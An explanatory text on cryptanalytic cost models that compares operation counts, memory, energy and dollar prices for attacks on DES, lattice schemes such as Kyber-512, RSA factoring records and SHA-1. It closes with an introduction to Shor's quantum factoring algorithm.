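NIST's categories compare attacks by every measure relevant in practice because different measures can give very different results. Two attacks can perform the same number of operations while one runs on cheap chips with almost no memory and the other needs a warehouse full of disks. An old idea for strengthening DES, the cipher with 56-bit keys, shows how this happens.

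Double DES encrypts each block twice, under two independent keys. Trying every pair of keys would take 2^112 attempts, but an attacker who knows one message block and its ciphertext can work forward from the message and backward from the ciphertext. The attacker encrypts the message block under all 2^56 possible first keys and stores each result in a table with its key, then decrypts the ciphertext under each possible second key and looks up the result. The right pair of keys gives the same intermediate block in both calculations. About 2^48 wrong pairs also match, because DES blocks have only 64 bits, but testing them on a second known block eliminates them.

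This meet-in-the-middle attack takes about 2^57 encryptions and decryptions, as many as it takes to try every key of a cipher with a 57-bit key. By that count, the second key adds a single bit of security. But trying every 57-bit key needs almost no memory, while the attack's table has 2^56 entries, which at 16 bytes each fill an exbibyte (2^60 bytes), or more than a million one-terabyte drives.

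### Trading memory for time

An attacker with less memory can build the table in pieces. If the memory holds w entries, the attacker stores results for w first keys, runs through all the second keys, then clears the table and repeats this with the next w first keys. This takes about 2^111/w operations on average. With 16 gibibytes of memory, w is 2^30 and the attack takes 2^81 operations.

*Parallel Collision Search with Cryptanalytic Applications* (van Oorschot and Wiener, 1996) described a much better method, which builds on John Pollard's way of finding collisions. Pollard's method feeds each output back in as the next input. There are finitely many values, so the sequence must eventually return to an earlier one and loop. The value just before the sequence enters the loop and the last value on the loop are different inputs with the same output. With n possible outputs, Pollard's method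 takes about 1.25√n steps and hardly any memory, so limited memory does not protect hash functions from collision search. But if 10,000 processors each run their own sequence, the search is only 100 times faster, because none detects when it reaches a value that another has already visited.

Parallel collision search solves this with distinguished points, which are values that are easy to recognize, such as those starting with 32 zeros. Each processor starts from a random value and follows the sequence, called a trail, until it reaches a distinguished point. It adds that point, the starting value and the number of steps to a shared list, then starts again from another random value. Two trails that meet stay together, so they end at the same distinguished point. When a point appears twice in the list, the attacker retraces both trails to find where they met. With 10,000 processors, the search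 is 10,000 times faster and stores only a tiny fraction of the values.

To break double encryption, the attacker uses a function that takes a key and one extra bit. The bit decides whether to encrypt the known message block or decrypt the known ciphertext under that key, and the result supplies the next key and bit. Repeating the function produces a trail of inputs. The two correct keys produce a collision, but so do about 2^56 other pairs of inputs, so the attacker has to keep finding collisions until the right one turns up. More memory speeds up the search because it stores more earlier trails that new ones can collide with. The attack takes about 7·2^84/√w encryptions, where w is the number of trails the memory can hold.

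| Memory | Table built in pieces | Parallel collision search |
|---|---|---|
| 16 gibibytes (w = 2^30) | 2^81 | 2^72 |
| 16 tebibytes (w = 2^40) | 2^71 | 2^67 |
| 1 pebibyte (w = 2^46) | 2^65 | 2^64 |

Van Oorschot and Wiener designed a $10 million machine with 5.3 million DES processors and 50 gigabytes of memory, which would find both keys of double DES in about four years. A machine at the same price could find a single DES key in 21 minutes, so the second key adds about 17 bits of security, not one. This figure depends on the budget, because a bigger machine has more memory as well as more processors. Spending four times as much makes the attack on double encryption eight times faster but ordinary key search only four times faster, so each fourfold increase in the budget removes one of the 17 bits.

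### What each unit leaves out

The simplest unit is the operation, with memory access adding little or nothing to the count. Cryptographers call this the RAM model, after random-access memory. A lookup counts as one step however large the table is, so double encryption appears to add almost no security. The model also doesn't define what one operation is, which matters when comparing an AES encryption with a step in a lattice attack.

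Counting logic gates, or operations on single bits, solves that second problem. Testing one AES-128 key takes about 2^15 gates, so NIST puts the full search at 2^143 gates. But a gate count ignores how far data have to travel. NIST allowed reading or writing one bit of memory to count as one gate, however large the memory. Bernstein (2023) reports that he and Tung Chou used this allowance to cut almost 10 bits from the gate count for the main step of an attack on Kyber-512, the lattice scheme that became the smallest version of ML-KEM. An attacker would gain nothing from that improvement if it relied on memory that nobody can build.

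One can instead state time and memory separately, which gives more information but doesn't rank attacks. For example, it doesn't show whether 2^57 encryptions with an exbibyte of memory are cheaper than 2^72 encryptions with 16 gibibytes. The two numbers also omit how many processors share the memory and how often they use it.

Area-time cost multiplies the amount of hardware by the time the attack occupies it. Memory that sits idle between lookups still counts, since nobody else can use it in the meantime. The measure leaves out electricity, so an idle chip counts as much as a busy one.

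Measuring energy gives yet another ranking. Bernstein (2022), in *Improved Dual Lattice Attack*, cites an estimate based on figures from Intel that accessing one bit in a memory of N bits takes as much energy as √N/2^5 bit operations. Reading or writing one 16-byte entry in an exbibyte of memory then takes as much energy as about 2^33.5 bit operations. The 2^57 accesses in the meet-in-the-middle attack are equivalent to about 2^90.5 bit operations, while the encryptions are equivalent to only about 2^72, if DES needs as many gates as AES. Parallel collision search with 16 gibibytes performs over 20,000 times as many encryptions but uses less energy in total, equivalent to about 2^87 bit operations. This measure omits hardware price and attack duration, and the constant in the formula will change with chip technology.

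### The cost of the wires

Area-time estimates can still be too low if they count processors and memory but not the connections between them. Wiener (2003), in *The Full Cost of Cryptanalytic Attacks*, also counted the wires and switches, and defined the full cost of an attack as the number of components multiplied by how long the attacker uses them.

Suppose n processors constantly read random locations in n blocks of memory, in a machine that fills a cube of volume V. A fixed share of the requests must cross the middle third of the cube, and each wire can carry a limited number at a time, so the number of long wires is proportional to n. Their length is proportional to the side of the cube, V^(1/3), so they take up a volume of about n·V^(1/3). The wires must fit inside the cube, so V must be at least about n^(3/2). A machine with a million times as many processors and memory blocks therefore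 needs about a billion times as much wiring.

An attacker can reduce the full cost by attaching fewer processors to the same memory. For an attack with T steps that constantly uses a memory of size m, Wiener found that the lowest achievable full cost is about T·m^(1/3). For double encryption with n possible values for each key, the simple meet-in-the-middle attack therefore has a full cost of about n^(4/3), and parallel collision search reduces this to n^(6/5). For DES these are about 2^75 and 2^67, ignoring constant factors. With only one processor attached to the exbibyte table, the full cost would be n², or 2^112, which is no better than trying every pair of keys.

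Full cost also removes some of the strange attacks from Section 2, such as the one that uses Hellman's precomputed tables. Wiener showed that even with the table already built, finding one key has about the same full cost as an exhaustive search, because full cost includes the hardware that holds the table. But with an improved version of Hellman's method, an attacker can look for many keys at once and, if there are n possible keys, find about n^(3/5) of them with the hardware and time of a single search.

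Wiring might cost more than the cube in this accounting implies, because chips are flat, or less, because wires are thin and cheap. Wiener answered that any machine large enough for these attacks consists of many boards stacked in racks, which makes it three-dimensional. Fast connections also need repeaters along their length, which take up space and add expense. In the best designs, wires never dominate the cost, so his results would be the same if wires had no thickness.

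### Bernstein's factoring circuits

In 2001 Daniel Bernstein applied the same accounting to factoring, the problem on which RSA's security depends. The best known method for large numbers, the number field sieve, has a sieving step that collects many relations between numbers and a matrix step that combines them, which needs an enormous memory. The logarithm of the method's cost grows roughly as a constant α times the cube root of the number's length. α is about 1.90 if only steps are counted, and about 2.85 for the full cost with a single processor attached to the memory. Bernstein designed a circuit in which small processors spread throughout the memory pass data to their neighbours, which lowered α for the full cost to about 1.98.

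For the same cost, an attacker can factor numbers about 3.01 times as long as before, a ratio given by the cube of 2.85/1.98. If this applied to keys in use, a budget that could factor 512-bit numbers would now be enough for numbers of about 1,540 bits. In *Analysis of Bernstein's Factorization Circuit* (June 2002), Lenstra, Shamir and colleagues agreed with Bernstein about the cost of the circuits but argued that the improvement over previously known methods was a factor of 1.17, and only under a cost measure they called non-standard.

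Bernstein replied by splitting 3.009 into three factors: 1.104 from an improved version of the conventional method, 2.337 from circuits for the sieving step, and 1.166 from circuits for the matrix step. The disagreement was therefore mostly about whether sieving with circuits was already a known method.

Lenstra and colleagues estimated that sieving for a 1,024-bit key would take 30 million ordinary PCs about a year, and considered such keys reasonably secure. Bernstein objected that they had assumed PCs without considering special circuits for sieving. He also denied that operation counts necessarily underestimate the difficulty of an attack. They can overestimate it if the assumed price per operation is too high, and he argued that a conservative estimate would have to assume a much lower price than a PC's.

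Wiener's later design, wired in three dimensions, lowered α further to 1.95. For a 1,024-bit number, this differs from the plain step count by less than a factor of five, ignoring terms that the formula leaves out. He also pointed out that sieving had required more resources than the matrix step in past factorizations, so even eliminating the matrix step would not have made them much faster. The choice of unit changed the theory a good deal, but he thought it gave no reason to change key sizes.

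### The dispute over Kyber-512

Kyber-512, a lattice scheme proposed as a standard, was supposed to be at least as hard to break as AES-128. Whether it met that target depended on the unit used to measure attacks.

To attack Kyber-512, an attacker turns the noisy equations in the public key into a lattice where the secret appears as an unusually short vector. The attacker then looks for short vectors by sieving, which is unrelated to the sieving used in factoring. It starts with an enormous collection of lattice vectors and looks for pairs that point in nearly the same direction, since subtracting one from the other gives a shorter vector. Repeating this with the shorter vectors gives still shorter ones. Comparing every pair would take too long, so the attacker first sorts the vectors into buckets by direction and compares only those in the same bucket. The collection might occupy 2^97 bits,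 or about 17 billion exbibytes. Another method, enumeration, needs little memory but takes more operations.

Cryptographers calculate the cost of an attack on a lattice scheme with programs called lattice estimators. Given the size of the secret, the modulus and the size of the errors, these programs search for the lowest-cost version of each known attack. The results depend on the chosen cost model. A common shortcut called Core-SVP gives a rough count of the attack's iterations, which is 2^118 for Kyber-512. In 2020 the Kyber team estimated the total at 2^151 gates, but said that unresolved questions could move this by 16 bits in either direction. The resulting range, 2^135 to 2^167 gates, includes the figure of 2^143 gates for AES-128.

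In April 2022 the Israeli organization Matzov published an improved dual attack, which it estimated would take 2^137 gates against Kyber-512. A dual attack guesses part of the secret and tests the guess with many short vectors from a related lattice. Each vector gives a score that is slightly more likely to be high if the guess is right, and the attacker adds up the scores. NIST acknowledged in November that the comparison by gate count was very close and that Kyber-512 might be a few bits below AES-128, but argued that the attack's use of memory would make up the difference.

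NIST's explanation, in an email that December, relied on the documents of two competing lattice schemes, NTRU and NTRU Prime. NIST inferred from them that memory access adds about 20 to 40 bits to the cost in the RAM model, more than the 6 bits needed to get from 137 to 143. Even if resolving the open questions lowered the cost by a further 16 bits, NIST thought an attack was unlikely to cost less than one on AES-128.

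Bernstein, a co-designer of NTRU Prime, responded in 2023 that NIST had multiplied two costs it should have added. In his example, an attack has 2^95 iterations, and each iteration uses 2^25 bit operations for computation plus memory access that costs as much as 2^35 bit operations. Each iteration costs 2^25 + 2^35, or barely more than 2^35, so the attack costs about 2^130. Multiplying the total computation, 2^120, by the memory cost of 2^35 gives 2^155, which is over 30 million times too high. He thought NIST had taken its 40 bits from an NTRU Prime table in which 2^129 iterations had a memory cost of 2^169. The memory cost in that table is 2^40 per iteration, but NIST applied it to a gate count that already included many gates per iteration. He estimated that memory access in the 2020 attacks on Kyber-512 cost about 2^154, and attacks had improved since.

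Bernstein (2023) also took the argument to NIST's mailing list, where Ray Perlner answered for the agency. Perlner said that 151 and 154 were not comparable, because the Kyber team's 151 included extra rounds of sieving and other overheads that the 154 left out. Many of these overheads would also multiply the cost of memory access, so he expected a full calculation to give significantly more than 2^154. But he did not defend the 2^191 that comes from adding 40 bits to 151, and said that NTRU Prime's estimate for memory access was probably a bit too high. The lattice cryptographer Chris Peikert agreed that these overheads multiply and called Bernstein's accusation categorically incorrect, although he had not seen detailed calculations of their size.

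Both sides had part of the arithmetic right. Extra iterations multiply the memory cost, as Bernstein acknowledged in his original post and repeated in a follow-up (Bernstein, 2023), but extra gates within an iteration do not. The memory cost therefore depends on how the 33 bits between 118 and 151 divide between the two. If 25 of them were gates within each iteration and 8 were additional iterations, Bernstein's estimate of the memory cost would rise from 2^154 to 2^162, well above AES-128 but far below 2^191. Neither side published a calculation of the actual division.

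That calculation would not have been enough, because an attacker who has to account for memory will choose a different attack. In *Structure of memory access in sieving*, a later thread that Bernstein (2023) started, he and John Schanck discussed a blog post in which Schanck had estimated the cost of moving data in sieving. Schanck's first estimate was 2^152 one-bit moves between neighbouring racks of computers. He corrected it to 2^142 because the original attack was optimized as if memory were free, and using larger buckets keeps more of the work local. The corrected estimate depends heavily on the machine. It ranges from 2^133 if one processor has all the memory to 2^159 if each processor has a single bit.

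Schanck thought that NIST's high estimate contained the same error, but that NIST's conclusion didn't depend on it. He denied that his results made Kyber-512 weaker than AES-128. His 142 can't be compared directly with AES-128's 143, because moving a bit between racks costs far more than operating a gate. His figure also covers only one part of the attack and leaves out computation. Bernstein, by contrast, pointed out that NIST had described the memory access as "apparently unstructured" and treated the cheaper method as a conjecture, although a 2021 paper on sieving with graphics processors had already used something close to it.

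Later work further reduced the importance of memory. Bernstein (2024) wrote that a new sieving method by Zhao, Ding and Yang makes memory-access costs "practically disappear". If he is right, NIST's main argument for rating Kyber-512 as harder to break than AES-128 is much weaker than it was in 2022.

The gate count that NIST started from was also uncertain. Matzov's analysis treated the scores in its dual attack as independent, and a 2023 paper asked in its title whether such attacks even work. Other researchers then proposed repairs or proved that simplified versions do work, but Bernstein noted that October that none of their papers gave a new cost for Kyber-512. The evidence neither established nor refuted the figure of 2^137.

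Official assessments remained favourable. CRYPTREC (2026), the Japanese government's cryptography evaluation programme, concluded that ML-KEM's parameters provide adequate margins against known attacks by ordinary and quantum computers. It recommended ML-KEM for government and critical infrastructure if implementations are protected against side-channel attacks, which exploit physical leaks such as power consumption. This judgement is about whether the scheme is safe to use, so it can be correct even if Kyber-512 falls a few bits short of AES-128's security level.

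### Should estimates favour the attacker?

A designer can count only operations and ignore memory, which usually favours the attacker, or try to estimate what a real machine would cost. The best argument for ignoring memory is that cryptanalysts keep finding ways to use less of it. Daniel Shanks's older method for the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm needs about √n steps and a table of √n entries, while Pollard's method needs about as many steps and almost no table. A designer who had relied on the size of Shanks's table for security would have chosen keys that were too short, whereas Pollard's method did not affect those who had counted only steps. The memory needed for sieving also seems to be falling.

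Realistic estimates are also easy to get wrong. In 2020 NIST set conditions for replacing gate counts with another measure. The new measure had to be about as accurate as gate counts for all known attacks, with as much confidence that the attacks had been optimized for it. It also had to reflect practical costs better, without turning underestimates into overestimates. These conditions are sensible, but NIST's own argument for Kyber-512 did not meet them. It took attacks that researchers had optimized on the assumption that memory is free, then added a cost for memory, which overstates the cost for an attacker who can redesign the attack.

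Treating memory as free can lead researchers to work on attacks that are only feasible on impossible machines, and it can distort comparisons between schemes. Bernstein complained that NIST used a free-memory model to exclude NTRU-509, a small version of NTRU, from the comparisons in its 2022 selection report, while keeping Kyber-512 and later defending it on the basis of memory costs. NIST said the report only reflected the categories that the designers had claimed, but according to Bernstein both teams had claimed the AES-128 level with memory costs included. An evaluator should at least use the same unit for every candidate.

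Larger security margins also require larger keys, which can slow down a connection. John Preuß Mattsson, a cryptographer at Ericsson, argued in the mailing-list thread that it is practically irrelevant whether Kyber-512 is slightly above or below AES-128 in security. A network packet typically carries about 1,300 bytes. Kyber-512's public key takes up 800 of them and the next size's takes up 1,184, which leaves much less room for other data.

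Treating memory as free is the better default for choosing keys that must last for decades, because overestimating the attacker wastes some bandwidth, while underestimating the attacker can expose everything the keys protected. The assumption is far too pessimistic for judging whether an attack is possible today. Even at 2^137 gates with free memory, breaking one Kyber-512 key would take about 67 million times as many bit operations as Bernstein estimates all Bitcoin mining performed in 2022. A designer who doesn't want to depend on how memory is counted can use the next size up, which adds about 700 bytes to each key exchange.

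## How much money does it take to break a key?

The dollar cost of an attack is the machine time it takes multiplied by the price of running a machine. The machine time is the number of operations divided by the number one machine performs per second. An attacker who rents machines pays an hourly rate. An attacker who buys them pays for electricity and for the hardware, with the hardware's price spread over its working life. As long as the work divides evenly, using more machines makes the attack faster without changing the total rent much.

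Hardware accounted for almost all the expense of one small factoring job. In July 2026, Januszewski and Heinrichs (2026), in *CUDA-MPQS*, factored RSA-155, a 512-bit challenge number published by the company RSA. They used 64 H100 graphics processors (GPUs) for 700.6 GPU-hours in total, which took 242 kilowatt-hours of electricity. At $0.1359 per kilowatt-hour, the price that *CyberForge* (2026) assumes for running the same type of chip, the electricity would cost $33. Renting the GPUs at about $3.50 an hour would cost roughly $2,450.

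Faster hardware can cost more for the same job. Januszewski and Heinrichs also factored the smaller RSA-150 in 302.9 GPU-hours, which would cost about $1,060 to rent. An earlier factorization of the same number took 11,664 core-hours on ordinary processors, which would cost about $230 at two cents per core-hour.

### A machine for one cipher

In 1998, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 to find 56-bit DES keys. EFF's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (1998) quotes Senate testimony that decrypting a single DES message had taken 14,000 Pentium-level computers over four months, resources the witness said the FBI did not have. According to EFF, its new machine tested 88 billion keys a second and found the key to a public challenge in 56 hours.

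The search was lucky to finish in 56 hours, having covered only a quarter of the keys. A full search would have taken nine and a half days, and an average one half as long. The machine was fast because more than 37,000 small search circuits worked in parallel, while an ordinary PC checked the promising keys they found. Most of the budget went on one-time research and design, according to Rambus, which later bought the firm that designed the machine. A second machine would therefore have cost much less, and a price per key that includes the design work overstates what an attacker with many targets would pay.

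### Factoring on rented computers

Factoring needs far more memory than key search, so people setting factoring records have mostly used general-purpose computers. By 2015 a non-expert could factor a 512-bit RSA key on Amazon's cloud in under four hours for $75, and hundreds or thousands of such keys were still in use. The table extends the comparison to later records. Its prices assume two cents an hour for a processor core and $3.50 an hour for a GPU, except for the 512-bit key and RSA-260, where the people who did the work gave their own price.

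| Number factored | Year | Machine time | Approximate price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512-bit key | 2015 | under four hours on a rented cluster | $75 |
| RSA-240 (795 bits) | 2019 | 900 core-years | $160,000 |
| RSA-250 (829 bits) | 2020 | 2,700 core-years | $470,000 |
| RSA-260 (862 bits) | 2026 | 4,900 GPU-days | $414,000 |
| RSA-896 (896 bits) | 2026 | 30 GPU-years | $920,000 |

Boudot, Gaudry and colleagues (2020) found in *Comparing the difficulty of factorization and discrete logarithm* that factoring RSA-240 took significantly less computation than earlier records had suggested, thanks to better parameters and variants of the number field sieve. Factoring RSA-250 took three times as long. Schneier on Security's *RSA-250 Factored* (2020) lists 2,700 core-years for RSA-250, with 2,450 for sieving and 250 for the matrix step.

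Emmanuel Thomé, who worked on both records, told Scientific American that he expected RSA-260 to take about three times as much computation as RSA-250 (*Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?*). At the table's prices, that would cost $1.4 million. Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, factored RSA-260 for less than a third of that. kjfriedo's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* reports that Lu used the same basic algorithm but moved the computationally heavy parts to GPUs, and that AI coding agents helped write and tune the code. Lu estimates that this made sieving about ten times cheaper than with the best publicly known implementation.

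Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored RSA-896 with the company's AI model Claude (Weis, 2026, *RSA-896*). *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that the computation took ten days and about 30 GPU-years. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) notes that Weis used idle GPUs, so the real expense was probably well below the rental price. Neither record needed a new factoring algorithm. AI agents did some of the engineering, which used to require a specialist team and isn't included in a price per operation.

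The standard formula for the number field sieve implies that factoring a 1,024-bit number takes about 30 times as much work as factoring RSA-896. That puts the rental price around $30 million, if the matrix step does not become a bottleneck. The price may already be lower. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that DeepMind's agents, working with cryptographers, found a cheaper way to factor such keys and another to forge signatures made with them. Keys of 2,048 bits and more remain secure.

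### Paying once to attack many keys

An attack costs much less per key if one computation helps break many keys. This is true of the original Diffie–Hellman key exchange, in which two computers agree on a public prime p and a number g, choose secret exponents a and b, and exchange g^a and g^b modulo p. An eavesdropper who can recover a from g^a can compute the shared key. Most of the work of recovering a depends only on p, and in 2015 millions of servers were using the same few primes.

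"Imperfect Forward Secrecy," the 2015 paper that introduced the Logjam attack, estimates that the preparatory work for one 1,024-bit prime would take 45 million core-years, or nearly $8 billion at two cents per core-hour. With custom chips, it estimates, a machine that handled one prime a year could cost hundreds of millions of dollars. After the preparatory work, breaking each key exchange would take about 30 core-days, or $14 at the same rate. Breaking the most common prime would have exposed connections to 18 percent of the million most popular HTTPS sites, and breaking a second would have exposed connections to 66 percent of VPN servers.

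The estimate for the preparatory work now looks high. The Logjam team assumed that computing a 1,024-bit discrete logarithm takes about 40 times as much work as factoring a 1,024-bit number. Boudot and colleagues did both at 795 bits on the same hardware and software, and the logarithm took only about three and a half times as long. If that ratio holds at 1,024 bits, the preparatory work for one prime would cost roughly $100 million at today's rental prices, without custom chips.

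### The falling price of a SHA-1 collision

SHA-1 is a hash function with 160-bit outputs, so a generic collision search takes about 2^80 hashes. In 2017 a team from Google and the Dutch research institute CWI exploited weaknesses in SHA-1 to find a collision with work equivalent to about 2^63 hashes. They used 6,500 processor-years and 110 GPU-years, and estimated that repeating the expensive phase on rented GPUs would cost between $110,000 and $560,000, depending on how long the attacker was willing to wait for low prices.

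An ordinary collision has limited uses, because both messages must begin the same way. In 2020 Gaëtan Leurent and Thomas Peyrin found a chosen-prefix collision, in which the attacker picks two different beginnings and computes endings that make the hashes match. They used it to create two PGP identity keys with different owners' names, so that a signature certifying one was also valid for the other. The computation took two months on 900 gaming GPUs and cost $75,000. Leurent and Peyrin estimated that repeating it would cost $45,000 and that an ordinary collision would cost $11,000.

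In 2012, the Intel researcher Jesse Walker forecast that a collision would cost $173,000 in 2018 and $43,000 in 2021. The actual cost fell faster because he accounted for cheaper hardware but not for better attacks.

### What Bitcoin mining can compute

Bitcoin mining is the largest computation that resembles key search. Miners change a counter in an 80-byte block header and apply SHA-256 twice, repeating until the output falls below a target. In late 2025 the network performed about 10^21 of these double hashes a second, or about 3.2 × 10^28 (2^94.7) a year. If the rate has doubled since then, the exponent of 2 rises by one.

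Nobody can use this network to break encryption keys. A mining chip has double SHA-256 built into its circuits, accepts only a block header as input, and reports only outputs that start with enough zeros. It cannot run AES, and it lacks the memory that factoring requires. An attacker would have to design and manufacture new chips. The cost of the network is still a guide to what those chips would cost, because a key search is as repetitive as mining and needs as little memory.

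Mining machines use around 20 joules per trillion double hashes. At $0.1359 per kilowatt-hour, a dollar of electricity pays for 1.3 × 10^18 double hashes, or about 2^60. Buying the machine, at around $15 for each trillion hashes per second, adds about a fifth to that cost if it runs for three years. So $1 per 2^60 operations is a reasonable round price for an attacker with custom chips. The gaming GPUs in Leurent and Peyrin's estimate performed about 2^48 SHA-1 computations per dollar. At the custom-chip price, a generic 2^80 search for a SHA-1 collision would cost about $1 million, plus the cost of designing the chip.

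Measuring attacks in energy avoids having to choose a price for hardware. In 2013 Lenstra, Kleinjung and Thomé compared keys by how much water could be brought to the boil with the energy needed to break them. They calculated that factoring RSA-768, a 768-bit number, had used enough energy to bring two Olympic swimming pools to the boil. Assuming the ordinary computers of the time, one pool corresponded to a 65-bit symmetric key, Lake Geneva to 90 bits, and all the water on Earth to 114 bits. Mining chips use about a thousand times less energy per operation, so the same energy can now break keys ten bits longer, about 75 bits for a pool and 124 for the world's water. Even with these chips, searching 2^128 keys would take about 15 times the energy needed to bring all the water on Earth to the boil.

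### Choosing keys by budget and year

Anyone choosing a key size today also needs to estimate what attacks will cost decades from now. Lenstra and Eric Verheul published a method for doing this around 2000. They started from the security that DES offered in 1982, when they judged it still adequate for commercial use, and asked what key size would give the same protection in a later year. Their default assumptions were as follows.

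- The computing power that a dollar buys doubles every 18 months.
- Attackers' budgets double every ten years.
- Better algorithms halve the work of factoring every 18 months, but do not help against a good symmetric cipher.

For a symmetric key in year y, this gives a length of 56 + (y − 1982) × (1/1.5 + 1/10) bits, which is 70 bits in 2000 and 90 in 2026. For RSA keys, the method also uses the number field sieve formula, scaled to match the 512-bit factorization of 1999. The resulting recommendation is about 2,240 bits for 2026, with 1,024 bits adequate only until about 2002.

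The hardware forecast was fairly accurate. Over three years of continuous use, EFF's machine could have tested about 2^45 DES keys per dollar, ignoring electricity. Reaching 2^60 hashes per dollar took about 28 more years, so the price per trial halved roughly every 22 months. This comparison is rough because a DES trial needs fewer gates than a double hash, while most of EFF's budget went to design.

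The factoring forecast was much too pessimistic. Together, its two trends implied that the price of factoring a 512-bit number would fall by a factor of about 2.6 million between 1999 and 2015. The 1999 factorization took about 36 years of computer time, or $36,000 if a year on one of those machines cost $1,000. By 2015 the price was $75, a drop by a factor of about 500. The number field sieve is still the best method, and improvements to it have been much smaller than the assumed halving every 18 months.

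EFF's machine broke DES in 1998, 16 years after 1982. With the same delay, somebody would have publicly factored a 1,024-bit key around 2018, and nobody has yet. Designers who followed the method therefore used keys somewhat longer than necessary. Abandoning 1,024-bit keys was still the right decision, because $30 million is well within a government's budget.

### Making each guess expensive

A designer can also make each of the attacker's operations cost more. This matters most for passwords, because people can't remember 128 random bits. A password of eight random printable characters has about 2^52.6 possible values. If a stolen database stores the password as a plain hash, an attacker can try every value on custom chips for less than a cent.

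In 2009 Colin Percival designed scrypt, a function that deliberately uses a lot of memory to turn a password into a key. It fills N blocks of memory, computing each from the one before, and then performs N more steps, each of which reads a block whose position depends on the previous result. Because the next block is unpredictable, an attacker must either store them all or take time to recompute them. Doubling N doubles both the memory and the time, so the attacker's chip area multiplied by time quadruples, while the user waits only twice as long. Percival estimated that, if deriving a key takes five seconds, cracking a password with custom hardware would cost about 4,000 times as much for scrypt as for bcrypt and 20,000 times as much as for PBKDF2, two older functions that need little memory.

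Suppose scrypt uses one gibibyte of memory, as it might to protect an encrypted file. Each guess writes and then reads about that much data, and an H100 can move roughly 3.35 terabytes a second, enough for about 1,500 guesses a second. At $3.50 an hour per H100, trying every eight-character password would cost about $4 billion. This protection depends on a high memory setting. The cryptocurrency Litecoin uses scrypt with only 128 kibibytes, and by 2014 manufacturers were selling chips to mine it.

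### Prices from 64 to 128 bits

The table shows the cost of a full search at $1 per 2^60 operations. An average search costs half as much. The third column gives the time for a machine as fast as the Bitcoin network in late 2025.

| Bits | Operations | Cost | Time at 10^21 operations a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1.8 × 10^19 | $16 | 0.02 seconds |
| 80 | 1.2 × 10^24 | $1 million | 20 minutes |
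| 100 | 1.3 × 10^30 | $1.1 trillion | 40 years |
| 112 | 5.2 × 10^33 | $4.5 quadrillion | 160,000 years |
| 128 | 3.4 × 10^38 | $300 quintillion | 11 billion years |

No one could pay the larger amounts. A 100-bit search would use about 7,000 terawatt-hours, nearly a quarter of the electricity the world generates in a year, and buying that much would drive up the price. A 112-bit search would cost about 40 times the world's annual economic output.

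The table is also wrong for attacks that don't suit custom chips. John D. Cook's *New RSA number factored* rates RSA-260 at 74 bits, which would cost $16,000 at the table's price, but Lu estimated $414,000, about 25 times as much. Cook estimates that a 2,048-bit key is about 2^34 times harder to break. Multiplying Lu's figure by 2^34 gives about $7 quadrillion, slightly more than the table's price for 112 bits, the level that standards assign to such keys.

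Having many targets can make an attack much cheaper. At the table's price, the multi-user attack that Chatterjee, Menezes and Sarkar examined would cost about $275 billion against 2^30 users with 128-bit keys, but $4 million if they had 112-bit keys. Neither figure includes the cost of making the comparisons.

Cheaper hardware lowers the table's prices more slowly. If the cost of an operation kept halving every 22 months, the price of a full search would fall to $1 billion in about 19 years for a 100-bit key, 41 years for a 112-bit key and 70 years for a 128-bit key.

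## What can an attacker with a quantum computer do?

The estimates in the last section assume the attack runs on an ordinary computer. A quantum computer would be slower than a laptop at most tasks, but it could run algorithms that, as far as anyone knows, no ordinary computer can simulate efficiently. Standards rate a 2,048-bit RSA key at 112 bits of security and a 15,360-bit key at 256. Switching to the longer key makes the best attack with an ordinary computer about 10^43 times harder. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* (Gidney and Ekerå, 2019) gives a formula for the number of demanding operations in a quantum attack, and by that formula the longer key makes the attack only about 420 times harder. A limit on an attacker's computing power therefore has to specify the kind of computer as well as the amount of work.

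A quantum computer stores data in qubits. The state of n qubits is a list of 2^n amplitudes, one for each n-bit string. Measuring the qubits gives one of these strings, and the probability of getting a particular string is the square of its amplitude's size. Each amplitude has a direction as well as a size, so amplitudes can add up or cancel out, which is called interference. A quantum computer can easily apply a function to all 2^n strings at once, but a measurement then gives only one result, chosen at random. A useful algorithm has to make the amplitudes of the wrong answers cancel.

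### Shor's algorithm

In 1994 Peter Shor found polynomial-time quantum algorithms for factoring and discrete logarithms. The factoring algorithm depends on a pattern in repeated multiplication. Modulo 15, the powers of 7 are 1, 7, 4, 13, 1, 7, 4, 13 and so on. They repeat with a period of 4, so 7^4 − 1 is a multiple of 15. It equals (7^2 − 1)(7^2 + 1), or 48 × 50. Since 15 divides the product but neither 48 nor 50, each of them must share a factor with 15. The greatest common divisor of 48 and 15 is 3, and the greatest common divisor of 50 and 15 is 5.

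Gidney and Ekerå note that a randomly chosen base gives the factors in this way at least half the time. If it doesn't, the attacker tries another base. An ordinary computer can do all of this quickly except find the period, which is usually enormous for a 2,048-bit number. The quantum computer finds the period as follows, in an example with exponents from 0 to 15.

1. Give all sixteen exponents e the same amplitude.
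2. Compute 7^e modulo 15 in a second set of qubits, so that each exponent is paired with its own result.
3. Measure the second set. If the result is 4, the remaining exponents are 2, 6, 10 and 14, which are one period apart. Measuring the exponent now would give one of them at random, which says nothing about the spacing.
4. Apply a quantum Fourier transform to the exponents. For each possible outcome k from 0 to 15, this adds one arrow per remaining exponent, turned by ke/16 of a full circle. For k = 4 the arrows make 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5 turns, so they all point the same way and add up. For k = 1 they make 1/8, 3/8, 5/8 and 7/8 of a turn and cancel. Only 0, 4, 8 and 12 survive.
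5. Measure the exponent qubits and divide by 16. The outcomes 4 and 12 give 1/4 and 3/4, and the denominator is the period. The outcomes 0 and 8 do not reveal it, so half of the runs have to be repeated.

In practice, the period rarely divides the number of exponents exactly, so the surviving outcomes are only close to the right fractions, and the algorithm needs a wider range of exponents to identify those fractions. Most recent designs use a variant by Martin Ekerå and Johan Håstad that has shorter exponents and finds the sum of the two primes instead of the period. The sum and the product determine the primes. For 15, the sum is 8, and the equation x^2 − 8x + 15 = 0 has the solutions 3 and 5.

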